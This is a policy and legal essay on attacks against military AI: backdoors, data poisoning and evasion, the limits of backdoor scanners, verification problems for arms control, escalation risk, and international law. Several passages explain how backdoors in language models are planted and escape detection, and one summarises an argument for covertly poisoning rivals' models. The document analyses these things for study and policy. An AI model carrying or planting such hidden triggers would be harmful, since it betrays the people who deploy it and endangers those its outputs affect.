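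An inspector could watch the whole training run, confirm that the trainer used the agreed program and data, and still miss a backdoor planted through the random numbers used in training. The inspector would also have to supply those numbers or make sure that they were generated honestly.

Later work has extended the result, but not to the systems that armed forces are likely to use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method followed by "obfuscation", which scrambles a program so that readers cannot follow it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that approach far from practical. They also point out that anyone can mislead the 2022 lattice model more effectively without the key than the key's holder can with it, so a spy would gain nothing by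 planting that backdoor.

One proposed backdoor works in networks with many layers and gives its owner an advantage by making two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether the backdoor is there. The proof requires a first layer of random numbers that compresses the input and does not change during training. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Standard language models do not meet these conditions.

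Detectors do much better against backdoors that attackers plant by ordinary methods. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner lets a language model write freely, then searches the text for triggers the model memorised in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

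Other tests have shown the limits of this approach. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used the same kind of free writing on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, only one of 512 texts related to the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models that had learned biased behaviour without any trigger. The scanner flagged none of them, although pieces of the biased content appeared in text from all 18. Resilience Media reports that methods for image models often struggle with language models.

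Removing a backdoor may be easier than proving that it is there. TrojAI's manager told the military electronics association AFCEA that training a smaller model from the suspect one was a fairly reliable way to remove some triggers. This helps a state protect itself but does not show whether a rival planted a backdoor. For now, the main practical obstacle is that an attacker can adapt to the known scanners, as Khilar's did, and a state's intelligence service would have the time and skill to do so.

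### Why inspection can backfire

Inspectors could in principle overcome some of this secrecy if a state let them see enough. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states usually refuse. In the paper's model, one state might secretly arm and another wants to stop it. Monitoring catches cheating with probability τ, which must be high enough to deter cheating (the "transparency requirement"). But inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. If τ is too high, the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if some value of τ is high enough to deter cheating and low enough that the inspecting state still prefers the deal.

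Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's main cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war of 2003. Their model also implies, unexpectedly, that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, however great the temptation to cheat.

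Inspections for attacks on machine learning would reveal much more than whether a country was preparing one. To check that a country was not preparing to deceive a rival's targeting system, inspectors would need to see its code, its test data and the models it practises attacks on. Some of those would be its own military models, since it has to test its own defences. An inspector who left with a model's parameters could help others carry out the most precise kind of evasion against it, which the agreement is meant to prevent.

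RAND's experiment suggests that the damage might sometimes be limited, because keeping the parameters secret did little to protect its test network. But that network was small, and the experiment did not cover poisoning. A list of a military model's training data sources could be very useful to someone who wants to corrupt the model. Military officials are also unlikely to give up secrecy because of one experiment.

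Two of the model's simplifying assumptions make its conclusions too optimistic. The first is that monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, whereas about 85 percent of the alarms in the forensic example above were false. The second is that everyone learns immediately when a state has succeeded in arming. That may be fair for a fleet, but a state could keep a backdoor secret for years.

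Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which properties of a technology make this trade-off mild or severe. They sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. States need closer monitoring when the uses look alike, and close monitoring exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

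| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspection, which states could accept | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

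Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators were in it when they tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures involved in inspection could create an unacceptable risk.

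Attacks on machine learning are hard to verify because they are difficult to distinguish from civilian work and because machine learning is so widely used. Vaynman and Volpe judge how recognisable a weapon is by its physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian use. The code for an attack has no distinctive physical form, its development looks like security testing, and converting it takes no longer than choosing a new target. Deployment is easier to observe, because adversarial paint on a truck is visible and poisoned web pages are public. Machine learning is already used throughout commerce, intelligence and weapons, so close inspection could expose secrets in any of these areas.

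Vaynman and Volpe's forecast that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable problems is an extrapolation by analogy. AI is not among their 24 cases because they left out technologies that only support other weapons, and the closest case is cyber weapons. One case is an exception, since states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention despite its serious verification problems. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states sometimes sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge when domestic politics makes a rival less predictable. A lack of verification therefore makes an agreement much less likely, and probably weaker, but does not rule it out.

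Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should manage how rivals behave rather than what they possess. A state could then respond only after an attack had done damage, but it would not have to let inspectors into its laboratories. This approach works best for attacks that leave visible evidence, such as painted vehicles, and worst for backdoors, because the victim may never learn of the attack.

### What could states check instead?

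Large computing sites are the easiest thing to monitor because of their size and heavy electricity use. Monitoring them can reveal who is able to train a leading model, but this has little bearing on evasion, since an attack can run in a second on free hardware. Model extraction is a partial exception because training a strong model on another model's answers takes a lot of computing power. Even then, the size of a site does not show whose answers its owner is using.

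Mittelsteadt proposes checks on weapons themselves. Inspectors would look only at the parts that humans are supposed to control, such as the firing mechanism, and trace where those parts get their instructions. The owner could keep the rest of the system secret, which would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors could also look for AI chips and see what they are connected to. These checks would help enforce a rule that a human must decide when to fire, but they would not show whether the weapon's owner attacks other countries' AI or whether somebody has tampered with the weapon's own model.

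Signing a model gives some protection against tampering. The developer calculates a digital fingerprint of the model and signs it, and any later change to the file produces a different fingerprint. A buyer can confirm who released the model and that nobody has altered it since. Signing does not detect problems introduced earlier, so a model would still pass if a dishonest developer had put a backdoor in it or poisoned data had introduced one.

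Bogdanov and colleagues found that their backdoor could serve as a kind of signature. Only the trainer knows a secret change to the input that leaves the output almost the same, so revealing it proves who trained the model. Anyone can check this by querying the model twice. An honest company might therefore hide the same kind of backdoor in its model as a spy would, so finding one would not prove bad intent.

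Records of where each piece of training data came from, known as data provenance, would be more useful against poisoning. A developer who finds a false claim in a model's answers could look for its source, remove it and retrain. But these records do not separate hostile text from harmless text, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several scanners on prompts containing backdoor triggers for a model that produces both text and images. Only one was useful, catching 70 percent of the triggers that replaced letters with look-alike characters. Almost nothing caught triggers made of inserted words. Even if provenance records led investigators to a website, the investigators would still have to show that a state ran it and meant to corrupt a model.

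Incident forensics is the only one of these checks that looks for attacks directly. Investigators would keep a record of what a system received, replay it on a copy of the model, and remove suspicious elements one at a time until the failure disappeared. This could identify a patch on a vehicle or hidden instructions in a document. It would be less conclusive for a backdoor, because an apparent backdoor might be a natural Trojan. The false alarms in the example above would also remain. To convince anyone else, the victim would have to share the model and its sensor recordings, exposing much of what it had refused to show inspectors.

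## Would states be safer if these attacks were restrained?

A government that cannot check whether its rivals keep an agreement needs a good reason to join one. The most developed argument for restraint comes from Hoffman (2021). *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* argued that because attacks on machine learning may require spying, they could push states to break into each other's computer networks in peacetime, which would make a later crisis more dangerous. Hoffman offered this as a possible worst case, not a prediction.

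### How attack and defence both lead to spying

Hoffman writes about software that protects networks, such as models that detect malware or intruders. Such a model is fairly easy to fool when anyone can buy it. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that the antivirus product Cylance treated files containing certain strings of characters as safe. When they added the strings to 384 malicious files, the model classified 84 percent of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that the trick worked universally and said it had fixed the flaw.

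Attackers cannot buy the software that guards a military network, and probing it from outside may alert the defender. Hoffman reasons that the most reliable approach is to break in while the system is in development, then steal the model or its training data, or plant a backdoor. In one experiment Hoffman cites, researchers tampered with one percent of the training data, and the model then classified specially marked malware as harmless 97 percent of the time.

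Defenders also have a reason to break into their rivals' networks. Retraining a model against one trick often leaves it open to others, and defenders face many attempts. Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike has pointed out that a detector with a 99 percent success rate will almost certainly fail at least once in 500 tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that it stops them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. A state worried about a particular rival would therefore like to know which tricks that rival has prepared, and the rival's own network is the best place to find out.

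The victim of a break-in cannot easily tell whether the intruder wants to attack or only to prepare a defence. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Hoffman argues that machine learning makes the dilemma worse, since a spy who copies a defensive model may also learn how to defeat it. An attack built for one version of a model may stop working when the defender retrains, which tempts the attacker to use the attack early in a crisis.

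Some evidence weighs against parts of this argument. Hoffman acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. Lohn notes that evasion and data poisoning can also work without a break-in, although Zhang and colleagues judged many evasion attacks infeasible partly because they require so much knowledge of the system. Hoffman's reasoning therefore fits closed military systems better than systems built from public models and data.

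### Hoffman's two assumptions

Hoffman assumes that machine learning can provide sophisticated, automated network defence on a large scale, at least for countries such as China and the United States. This looks partly right. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, judged that AI had on balance helped defenders, but warned that this might not last.

But AI also helps defenders by finding mistakes in ordinary software, which Hoffman's argument does not cover. A preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). Once developers have fixed a mistake, the defence does not depend on a model that an attacker could deceive, so it gives states little reason for the spying that Hoffman describes.

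The same progress makes break-ins easier. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that AI agents will relieve the shortage of expert hackers, the main limit on what states can achieve with cyberattacks. States will probably break into each other's networks more often whether or not they attack machine learning systems, so restraining those attacks would remove only some of the danger.

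The other assumption is that the weaknesses researchers had found by 2021 would persist. So far they have, as Nasr and colleagues' tests of defences for language models showed. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* also warns that fixing one weakness may amplify others.

Hoffman also considered what would happen if this assumption failed. If machine learning became as secure as modern encryption, defenders would no longer need to spy on attackers, but attackers, unable to fool a finished system, would have more reason to sabotage it during development. If security made no progress at all, attackers could succeed without breaking in early, but defenders would have more reason to spy on them to learn their methods.

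Most of the danger in Hoffman's account comes from the break-ins, so a ban on poisoning and evasion that allowed espionage would leave that danger largely in place. Hoffman recommends that states explore mutual restraint on the most destabilising operations. Planting a backdoor in a widely used model is a good candidate, because it could expose civilian systems and a third party might find the backdoor and use it.

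### RAND Europe's findings

A newer study, RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), covers attacks on military AI more broadly, along with critical infrastructure. The UK Foreign Office commissioned the study, in which RAND Europe analysed five scenarios to show the range of ways such attacks could affect strategic stability. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by force. Scenarios can show how harm might come about, but not how likely it is.

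The researchers found that a vulnerability in a system can weaken a country's defences even if nobody exploits it. If rivals and allies believe that British military AI is easy to fool, British promises to defend an ally become less credible. Restraint by other states would help only if the allies believed in it, while protecting the systems better would help even if they didn't.

They also found that attacks on AI may tip the balance between offence and defence towards offence, but this is uncertain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars in the older debate about ordinary cyberattacks lean towards the view that attackers have the edge but have reached no consensus. The outdoor tests by Zhang and colleagues also showed that evasion is much harder in the field than on a computer.

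Commanders may mistake a malfunction for an attack, or an attack for a malfunction. Attacks are also hard to attribute, which makes miscalculation more likely. Non-state groups add to the confusion as the tools spread. An agreement between governments would not bind those groups, and a government that broke the agreement could blame them.

The last finding concerns command, control and communications, the systems through which armed forces receive information and pass on orders. Because some of these systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a state that meant to disrupt only conventional operations could accidentally damage its rival's nuclear systems. This is a strong argument for restraint because it applies even if no one wants a nuclear crisis. RAND Europe's recommendations include sturdier systems, agreed red lines and better communication between rivals, but not a ban.

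### The case for using these attacks

Conti (2025), in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia, starting in peacetime. Conti is a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity. Agents could do this through a hacked network, a contractor, a university laboratory or, most riskily, an engineer on the rival's staff. The rival's drones might then fail to recognise American vehicles.

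Conti's case has considerable merit. Poisoning takes little effort compared with finding it. Even a partial success has value, because a rival that discovers something is wrong may stop trusting its targeting software and return to slower human methods. There is also a humanitarian argument. A drone that fails to recognise a truck spares the driver, while an air strike on the drone factory would kill people, and a state that renounced poisoning might have to do more bombing. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advise the US military to look for ways of using AI that take advantage of deception, among other things, which suggests that giving up a form of deception would be a real loss.

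Lohn, who is more sceptical, concedes that such attacks might stop rivals from fielding "worrisome AI weapons". This benefit conflicts with Conti's plan, because a rival will hold back a weapon only if it suspects that the weapon is unreliable, and secret poisoning works best if the rival suspects nothing and fields the weapon. Published research that shows how easily such weapons fail might discourage rivals without any sabotage. Lohn concludes that the benefits of offensive use often do not outweigh the drawbacks, partly because it could alienate the researchers who build the technology and the public who rely on it.

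Conti admits several risks. Rivals can mount the same kinds of attack, and the United States is especially exposed because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. A rival may also keep using a damaged system that can still cause destruction. If that system then kills civilians, the rival may blame the United States, particularly if it finds evidence of tampering. To limit these risks, Conti proposes backdoors that activate only in narrowly defined military situations.

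That answer relies on precision that an attacker may not be able to achieve, because it usually cannot test the finished weapon. A recent accident shows the harm that wrong data can do. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. A preliminary American investigation found the United States responsible. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), the targeting information was about ten years old and still treated the school as part of a neighbouring military base. Nobody had poisoned that data, but a rival that corrupted a military's target records to protect its own bases could cause a similar disaster, a danger that Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* also describes.

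### Are the dangers new?

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that attacks on military AI need rules of their own. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Kunertova reviewed published documents, interviewed experts, tested the results in a closed workshop and then developed future scenarios.

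The experts thought an enemy would most likely blind sensors, spread misinformation to confuse algorithms, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. Of these, only misinformation is clearly an attack on machine learning. The experts rated people as the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. Kunertova concludes that military AI has no new kinds of vulnerability compared with other computer systems, although failures matter more once commanders depend on it.

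Workshop participants also ranked possible responses to a large attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. They tended to put diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, first, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwave weapons. They saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics the least likely response and the most escalatory, and agreed that setting one off over NATO territory would be unacceptable. Kunertova infers that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties drive escalation, rather than the use of AI.

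If that is right, governments could judge a poisoned model by its results, as they would any other sabotage, and a special rule would add little. But the workshop tested an attack that used AI, not an attack on AI. Everyone in the Baltic scenario could see the drones and the damage, whereas a state whose warning model has failed may not know whether anyone caused the failure. Kunertova accepts part of this point, writing that losing a clear picture of events during a crisis makes misjudgement more likely and that interference is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. Kunertova also writes that a successful attack on a system that a military unit depends on may justify a harsher response than cyber exchanges usually do.

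### A false alarm, step by step

An AI error nearly led to a clash between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command put intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. American troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation, according to CNN's reporting as summarised in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. One source told CNN that "it almost started a war". CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake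 Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

That was a fault, and the officials only had to discover that the report was wrong. Officials face a harder problem if they also suspect sabotage. Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are close to war. A uses a model to detect missile launches in satellite images, and one night the model reports several launches from B.

A's commanders check their radar, which works independently of the model, and find nothing in the air. The alarm was false, and they now have to work out what caused it. If it was sunlight on clouds, engineers can fix the model. If B tampered with the model, B may also have made it miss real launches, perhaps because B plans to attack. The commanders could put A's forces on higher alert, but B would notice and might think that A was preparing to strike first.

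Let q be the probability of sabotage, F the harm of a needless alert, and S the harm of not raising the alert when the sabotage is real. Raising the alert does less expected harm when q × S > (1 − q) × F, or q > F / (F + S). If the commanders think that ignoring real sabotage is nine times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), so they would raise the alert at any probability above 10 percent, even if they thought the failure was probably an accident.

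Suppose the tension leads them to put the probability of sabotage at 20 percent. Then A's security service reports that B broke into the model developer's network a year ago. Assume A would discover such a break-in in 60 percent of sabotage cases but also in 10 percent of ordinary faults, because B spies on A's contractors anyway. The discovery multiplies the odds of sabotage by six, from 1:4 to 6:4, raising the probability to 60 percent. The table compares this with a case in which both states have promised not to attack warning systems and A trusts the promise enough to start at 5 percent. All the numbers are invented.

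| | Before A learns of the break-in | After A learns of the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| **No promise** | 20 percent: raise the alert | 60 percent: raise the alert |
| **A promise that A largely trusts** | 5 percent: stay calm | 24 percent: raise the alert |

Under a rule that bans attacks but allows spying, B's promise reassures A only if A trusts it, and only until a break-in comes to light. A's commanders could then ask B for an explanation, but B would deny sabotage whether or not it was guilty. B might even believe its denial, because it may have poisoned images that A uses to find tanks without knowing that A's warning model learned from the same images.

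Technical precautions can also help. RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026) recommends that British defence organisations have tools to verify and cross-check information, and stronger safeguards against accidental escalation. In the example, the radar showed whether an attack was under way. A separately built backup model would reduce the harm of staying calm, because A could switch off the suspect model and still have warning of an attack. If that harm fell from nine times to three times the harm of a needless alert, the threshold would rise from 10 to 25 percent, and A would stay calm even in the table's case of a trusted promise and a discovered break-in.

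A backup model and a promise not to attack warning systems therefore work better together than either does alone. The case for restraint is also strongest for warning systems, because a mistake could start a nuclear war and a state that does not intend to strike first gains little militarily from deceiving them. The case is much weaker for painted trucks, because it is clear who painted them.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

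Research could settle several of these disputes. Governments could run war games in which some teams face a model that has failed and others face signs of sabotage, and see whether the second group escalates more often. This would test Kunertova's view that effects drive escalation. Armed forces could poison copies of their own targeting models to see whether a backdoor stays within the limits that Conti proposes. It would be much harder to find out whether rivals would reciprocate American restraint, because states keep their operations secret.

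Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The nine-to-one ratio in the example is partly a judgement about how much risk of war a government should accept to avoid being caught unprepared. People can also disagree about whether the state that corrupted a weapon or the state that fired it is responsible when it kills civilians. Conti accepts that data poisoning could erode trust in AI around the world, but holds that protecting American service members justifies it if the operation has legal authority and ethical oversight. Someone who gives foreign civilians the same weight as American soldiers could accept all of Conti's predictions and still oppose the policy.

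## What does existing international law forbid?

Conti's Lieber Institute article defends covert poisoning mainly on the basis of American law, under which the president can approve a covert operation and must notify Congress. Whether international law allows it is a separate question. No treaty deals specifically with attacks on machine learning, so lawyers apply general rules from treaties and from customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and believe they must. Different rules apply in peace and in war, and a single act of poisoning can have effects in both.

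### Force and intervention in peacetime

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. States may use force when the other state consents, when the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence against an armed attack. To decide whether a cyber operation counts as force, lawyers usually compare its scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons. Software that makes a factory explode could qualify, but taking a website offline normally would not.

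*Attacking Big Data* (2024), by Corn and Jensen on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, asks whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. Corn, a former chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, and Jensen think that poisoning this data is unlikely to be a use of force, because most cyber operations fall below that threshold even when they are disruptive. States have also been slow to call cyber operations uses of force. Many lawyers apply the term to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, but no state has.

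This reasoning is strongest at the moment when somebody alters the data, because nothing has broken yet, but the later consequences could be much worse. Corn and Jensen themselves give an example of past sabotage in which the United States let the Soviet Union acquire software with hidden flaws in the early 1980s. They say the software led to a major pipeline disaster, though some historians doubt that story. If a poisoned model caused a similar disaster in China, the Chinese government would have a much better argument that the United States had used force, provided it could prove the connection.

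A second rule forbids a state to intervene in another's affairs. In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that an intervention breaks this rule if it is coercive and concerns something the other state may decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. How a state equips its armed forces seems to qualify, since the court also held that the only limits on a state's armaments are those it has accepted. Whether poisoning military data breaks the rule therefore depends mostly on whether it is coercive.

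Corn and Jensen argue that whether data poisoning is coercive depends on what the poisoner wants to achieve. Who owns the data may affect whether the matter is China's to decide, but has little bearing on coercion. If the United States corrupted the data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right, that could be coercion. They would judge each case separately, considering the data's origin and its value to China's AI development, and they admit that there is little state practice to go on.

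The meaning of coercion is unsettled. On a narrow reading, a state coerces another only by putting pressure on its decisions. A government that doesn't know its data is corrupt feels no pressure, so secrecy would, oddly, make the operation lawful. On a broader reading, taking away a state's ability to carry out its decisions is also coercive. Conti's plan to make a rival's drones fail would be hard to defend on that reading. Corn and Jensen's phrase about depriving China of a right is compatible with the broader reading, although their overall conclusion is more permissive.

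The test also depends on the poisoner's intentions, which a victim can rarely prove. It applies equally to both sides, so if carefully limited poisoning of Chinese data is lawful, the same poisoning of American data is lawful too.

International law lets a state take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps in response to another state's breach. Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases China breaks no rule simply by developing AI, so the United States could not justify poisoning as a countermeasure.

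### Is the break-in itself unlawful?

States disagree about whether a cyber operation can be unlawful just because it violates another state's sovereignty, meaning its authority over its own territory. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three positions. France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorised access to computers on another state's territory is a violation, even if it does no damage. Most Western states and Japan accept that sovereignty is a rule but require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with government functions. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, the best-known study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the same view. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

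Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a drone maker's server and plants a backdoor by altering some training images. On the French view, the operation is unlawful from the moment of the break-in. On the Tallinn view, the drone maker's government must show some damage or loss of function, but the model works normally until the trigger appears. Kurosaki notes that one could call the model impaired from the start, but nobody could demonstrate this until it failed, perhaps years later. On the British view, the government would have to show coercion, and Kurosaki thinks secretly altering data does not deprive a state of its freedom to choose its policies.

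A government that cannot call the operation against it unlawful cannot take countermeasures, though it can still impose sanctions or expel diplomats. It might also plead necessity, but that requires a grave and imminent danger, which is difficult to establish from a hidden flaw. Kurosaki cites a 2023 trial in which Britain, the United States and Australia linked their drones and retrained AI models in flight. If a rival had poisoned that shared system, Britain would have had no clear basis under its own legal position for calling the intrusion a violation of sovereignty.

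Kurosaki argues that governments will move towards the French view because they now treat training data and model parameters as national security assets, and that customary law already appears to be moving that way. This is plausible, but the states with the strongest intelligence services have a lot to lose, since the rule would make their quiet intrusions unlawful. China and Russia invoke sovereignty while other governments accuse them of large-scale hacking. Kurosaki replies that a state weakens a rule by claiming a right to break it, but China and Russia deny the intrusions.

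Even the French view leaves large gaps. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of major training datasets for as little as $60. The researchers bought lapsed web addresses that the datasets still linked to, which required no break-in. The operators of the Pravda network simply publish articles, and someone who extracts a model's abilities through a public chatbot asks questions like any other customer. A company that hides a backdoor in its own model before selling it has not gained unauthorised access either. A rule against unauthorised access protects best against theft of a model's parameters and tampering with closed systems.

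### When an operation counts as an attack in war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, applies once an armed conflict begins. Many of its rules on fighting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

In IHL, "attack" has a narrower meaning than in computer science. It means an act of violence against the opponent, and lawyers increasingly include acts that are not violent in themselves but can be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. Changing numbers in a file can therefore be an attack if someone is likely to die as a result. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, point out that American military manuals use the word more loosely, to include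 jamming and manipulating an enemy's information. A soldier ordered to "attack" enemy data may therefore not be carrying out an attack in the legal sense.

The distinction matters because attackers have the strictest duties. They must aim only at military targets, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and refrain if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A party whose operation is not an attack must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it does not have to weigh likely civilian harm against the military advantage.

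IHL protects civilian "objects" from attack, and a data centre is an object. It can lose its protection if it helps one side fight, for example by supporting AI that selects targets, as ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains. Whether the data inside it is also an object is disputed. Traditional readings cover only tangible things. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Thanapat Chatinakrob argued at a Singapore meeting that data deserves the same protection as physical infrastructure if it does a comparable job.

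On the traditional reading, corrupting a civilian archive of satellite photographs does not damage an object, so it is an attack only if the person doing it can expect injury or physical damage to follow. On Chatinakrob's reading, the archive itself could be protected, depending on what it is used for.

### Handbags near a market

When an opponent deceives a weapon into hitting the wrong people, either side could be responsible. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) starts from the ordinary rule for decoys and camouflage, under which deceiving an enemy weapon is normally lawful and the side using the weapon, which Kwik calls the deployer, has the attacker's duties. If a decoy causes a bomb to miss and hit a house, the attack is still attributed to the side that dropped the bomb, which should have allowed for predictable tricks.

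Kwik then imagines an autonomous weapon operating near a busy market. The opponent makes it classify handbags as rifles, so that it fires at shoppers instead of the opponent's soldiers. In a similar example, the opponent does this by handing out bags printed with a suitable pattern. If the opponent wants the shoppers to die, this is an unlawful attack on civilians and possibly a war crime. If the opponent only wants the weapon to waste its ammunition, Kwik still considers the opponent an attacker, because anyone can foresee that the weapon will fire at the shoppers. The opponent would have to check the targets and weigh the civilian harm, just as if its own soldiers were shooting. It could hardly satisfy those duties in a crowded market.

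A sticker that merely hides a tank makes the weapon fire less. Kwik's main view is that using such a sticker is not an attack. One could argue that it is, because it seriously weakens an enemy's military capacity, but calling it an attack would make little practical difference because the sticker adds little risk to civilians.

Between these cases, Kwik's answer depends on how clearly the person behind the trick can foresee harm. Suppose an insurgent group reduces the accuracy of a weapon that guards convoys. In a city, the group can expect the weapon to shoot civilians, so it may have the attacker's duties, though it may not in open country. Poisoning that makes a weapon more likely to fire will usually be too remote from the harm to count as an attack if the deployer later decides whether and where to use the weapon. A backdoor is the most likely to count as an attack, because whoever plants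 it chooses when to set it off and what it does.

In all these cases, the deployer must keep checking that its weapon is reliable and intervene if it notices the weapon endangering civilians. But Kwik limits these duties to tricks that the deployer could foresee and identify, which excludes many patterns that people cannot see. Kwik therefore gives whoever made the trick the attacker's duties as well, since otherwise neither side might take precautions for the people in the market.

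Kwik's test goes further than the Oslo Manual of 2020, a non-binding restatement of parts of the law of war by a group of experts. Under the manual, someone who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use to the extent of that control. This also applies to partial control if the person chooses the targets, or intends the weapon to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If the person only foresees indiscriminate fire, interfering with the weapon may breach the duty of constant care, but the deployer keeps the legal duties of an attacker. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27* includes a clearer case of control, in which one state hacks into an enemy's missiles and redirects them in flight.

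Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions is the same as controlling its weapons. Corn mentions the dummy parachutists the Allies dropped over inhabited parts of Normandy on D-Day to draw German troops away from the beaches. On a broad reading of Kwik's test, the Allies would have had the attacker's duties for German fire they could expect to hit villagers. Corn also worries that shifting responsibility could relieve the deployer of its own duty to take precautions.

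Kwik avoids part of this problem by leaving duties on both sides. The two positions differ most over ordinary decoys, where Corn's caution is more convincing because soldiers who see a decoy can look again before they fire. A deployer has no such chance with an invisible pattern, which favours Kwik's approach. Russia's painted aircraft fall between these cases. A drone fooled by one on an airfield will probably hit concrete. If Russia painted the same outlines beside a block of flats, Kwik's test could make Russia an attacker, even though a person watching the drone's video might see that the aircraft were fake.

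Neither view has the force of law, and both raise problems of proof. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technical details, since someone who builds a backdoor with a precise trigger almost certainly wanted the result. But only the deployer is likely to have the records, and would have to disclose them. Kwik expects the test to be most useful to commanders who want to obey the law and need to know their duties.

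### Ruses and perfidy

International humanitarian law allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by deceiving them into believing that the law protects them or requires them to protect others. Examples include feigning surrender in order to attack and opening fire from a vehicle marked with a red cross. The ban exists because soldiers who cannot trust these signals will stop respecting them, and people who really need protection will suffer.

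A pattern that stops a model from detecting a tank is a lawful ruse. It is less clear whether a pattern that makes the model label the tank "ambulance" is perfidy. Kwik argued in 2024 that the ban on perfidy covers only the deception of people, because software has no beliefs to betray. The argument for perfidy would be stronger if a human operator cancelled a strike after seeing the false label.

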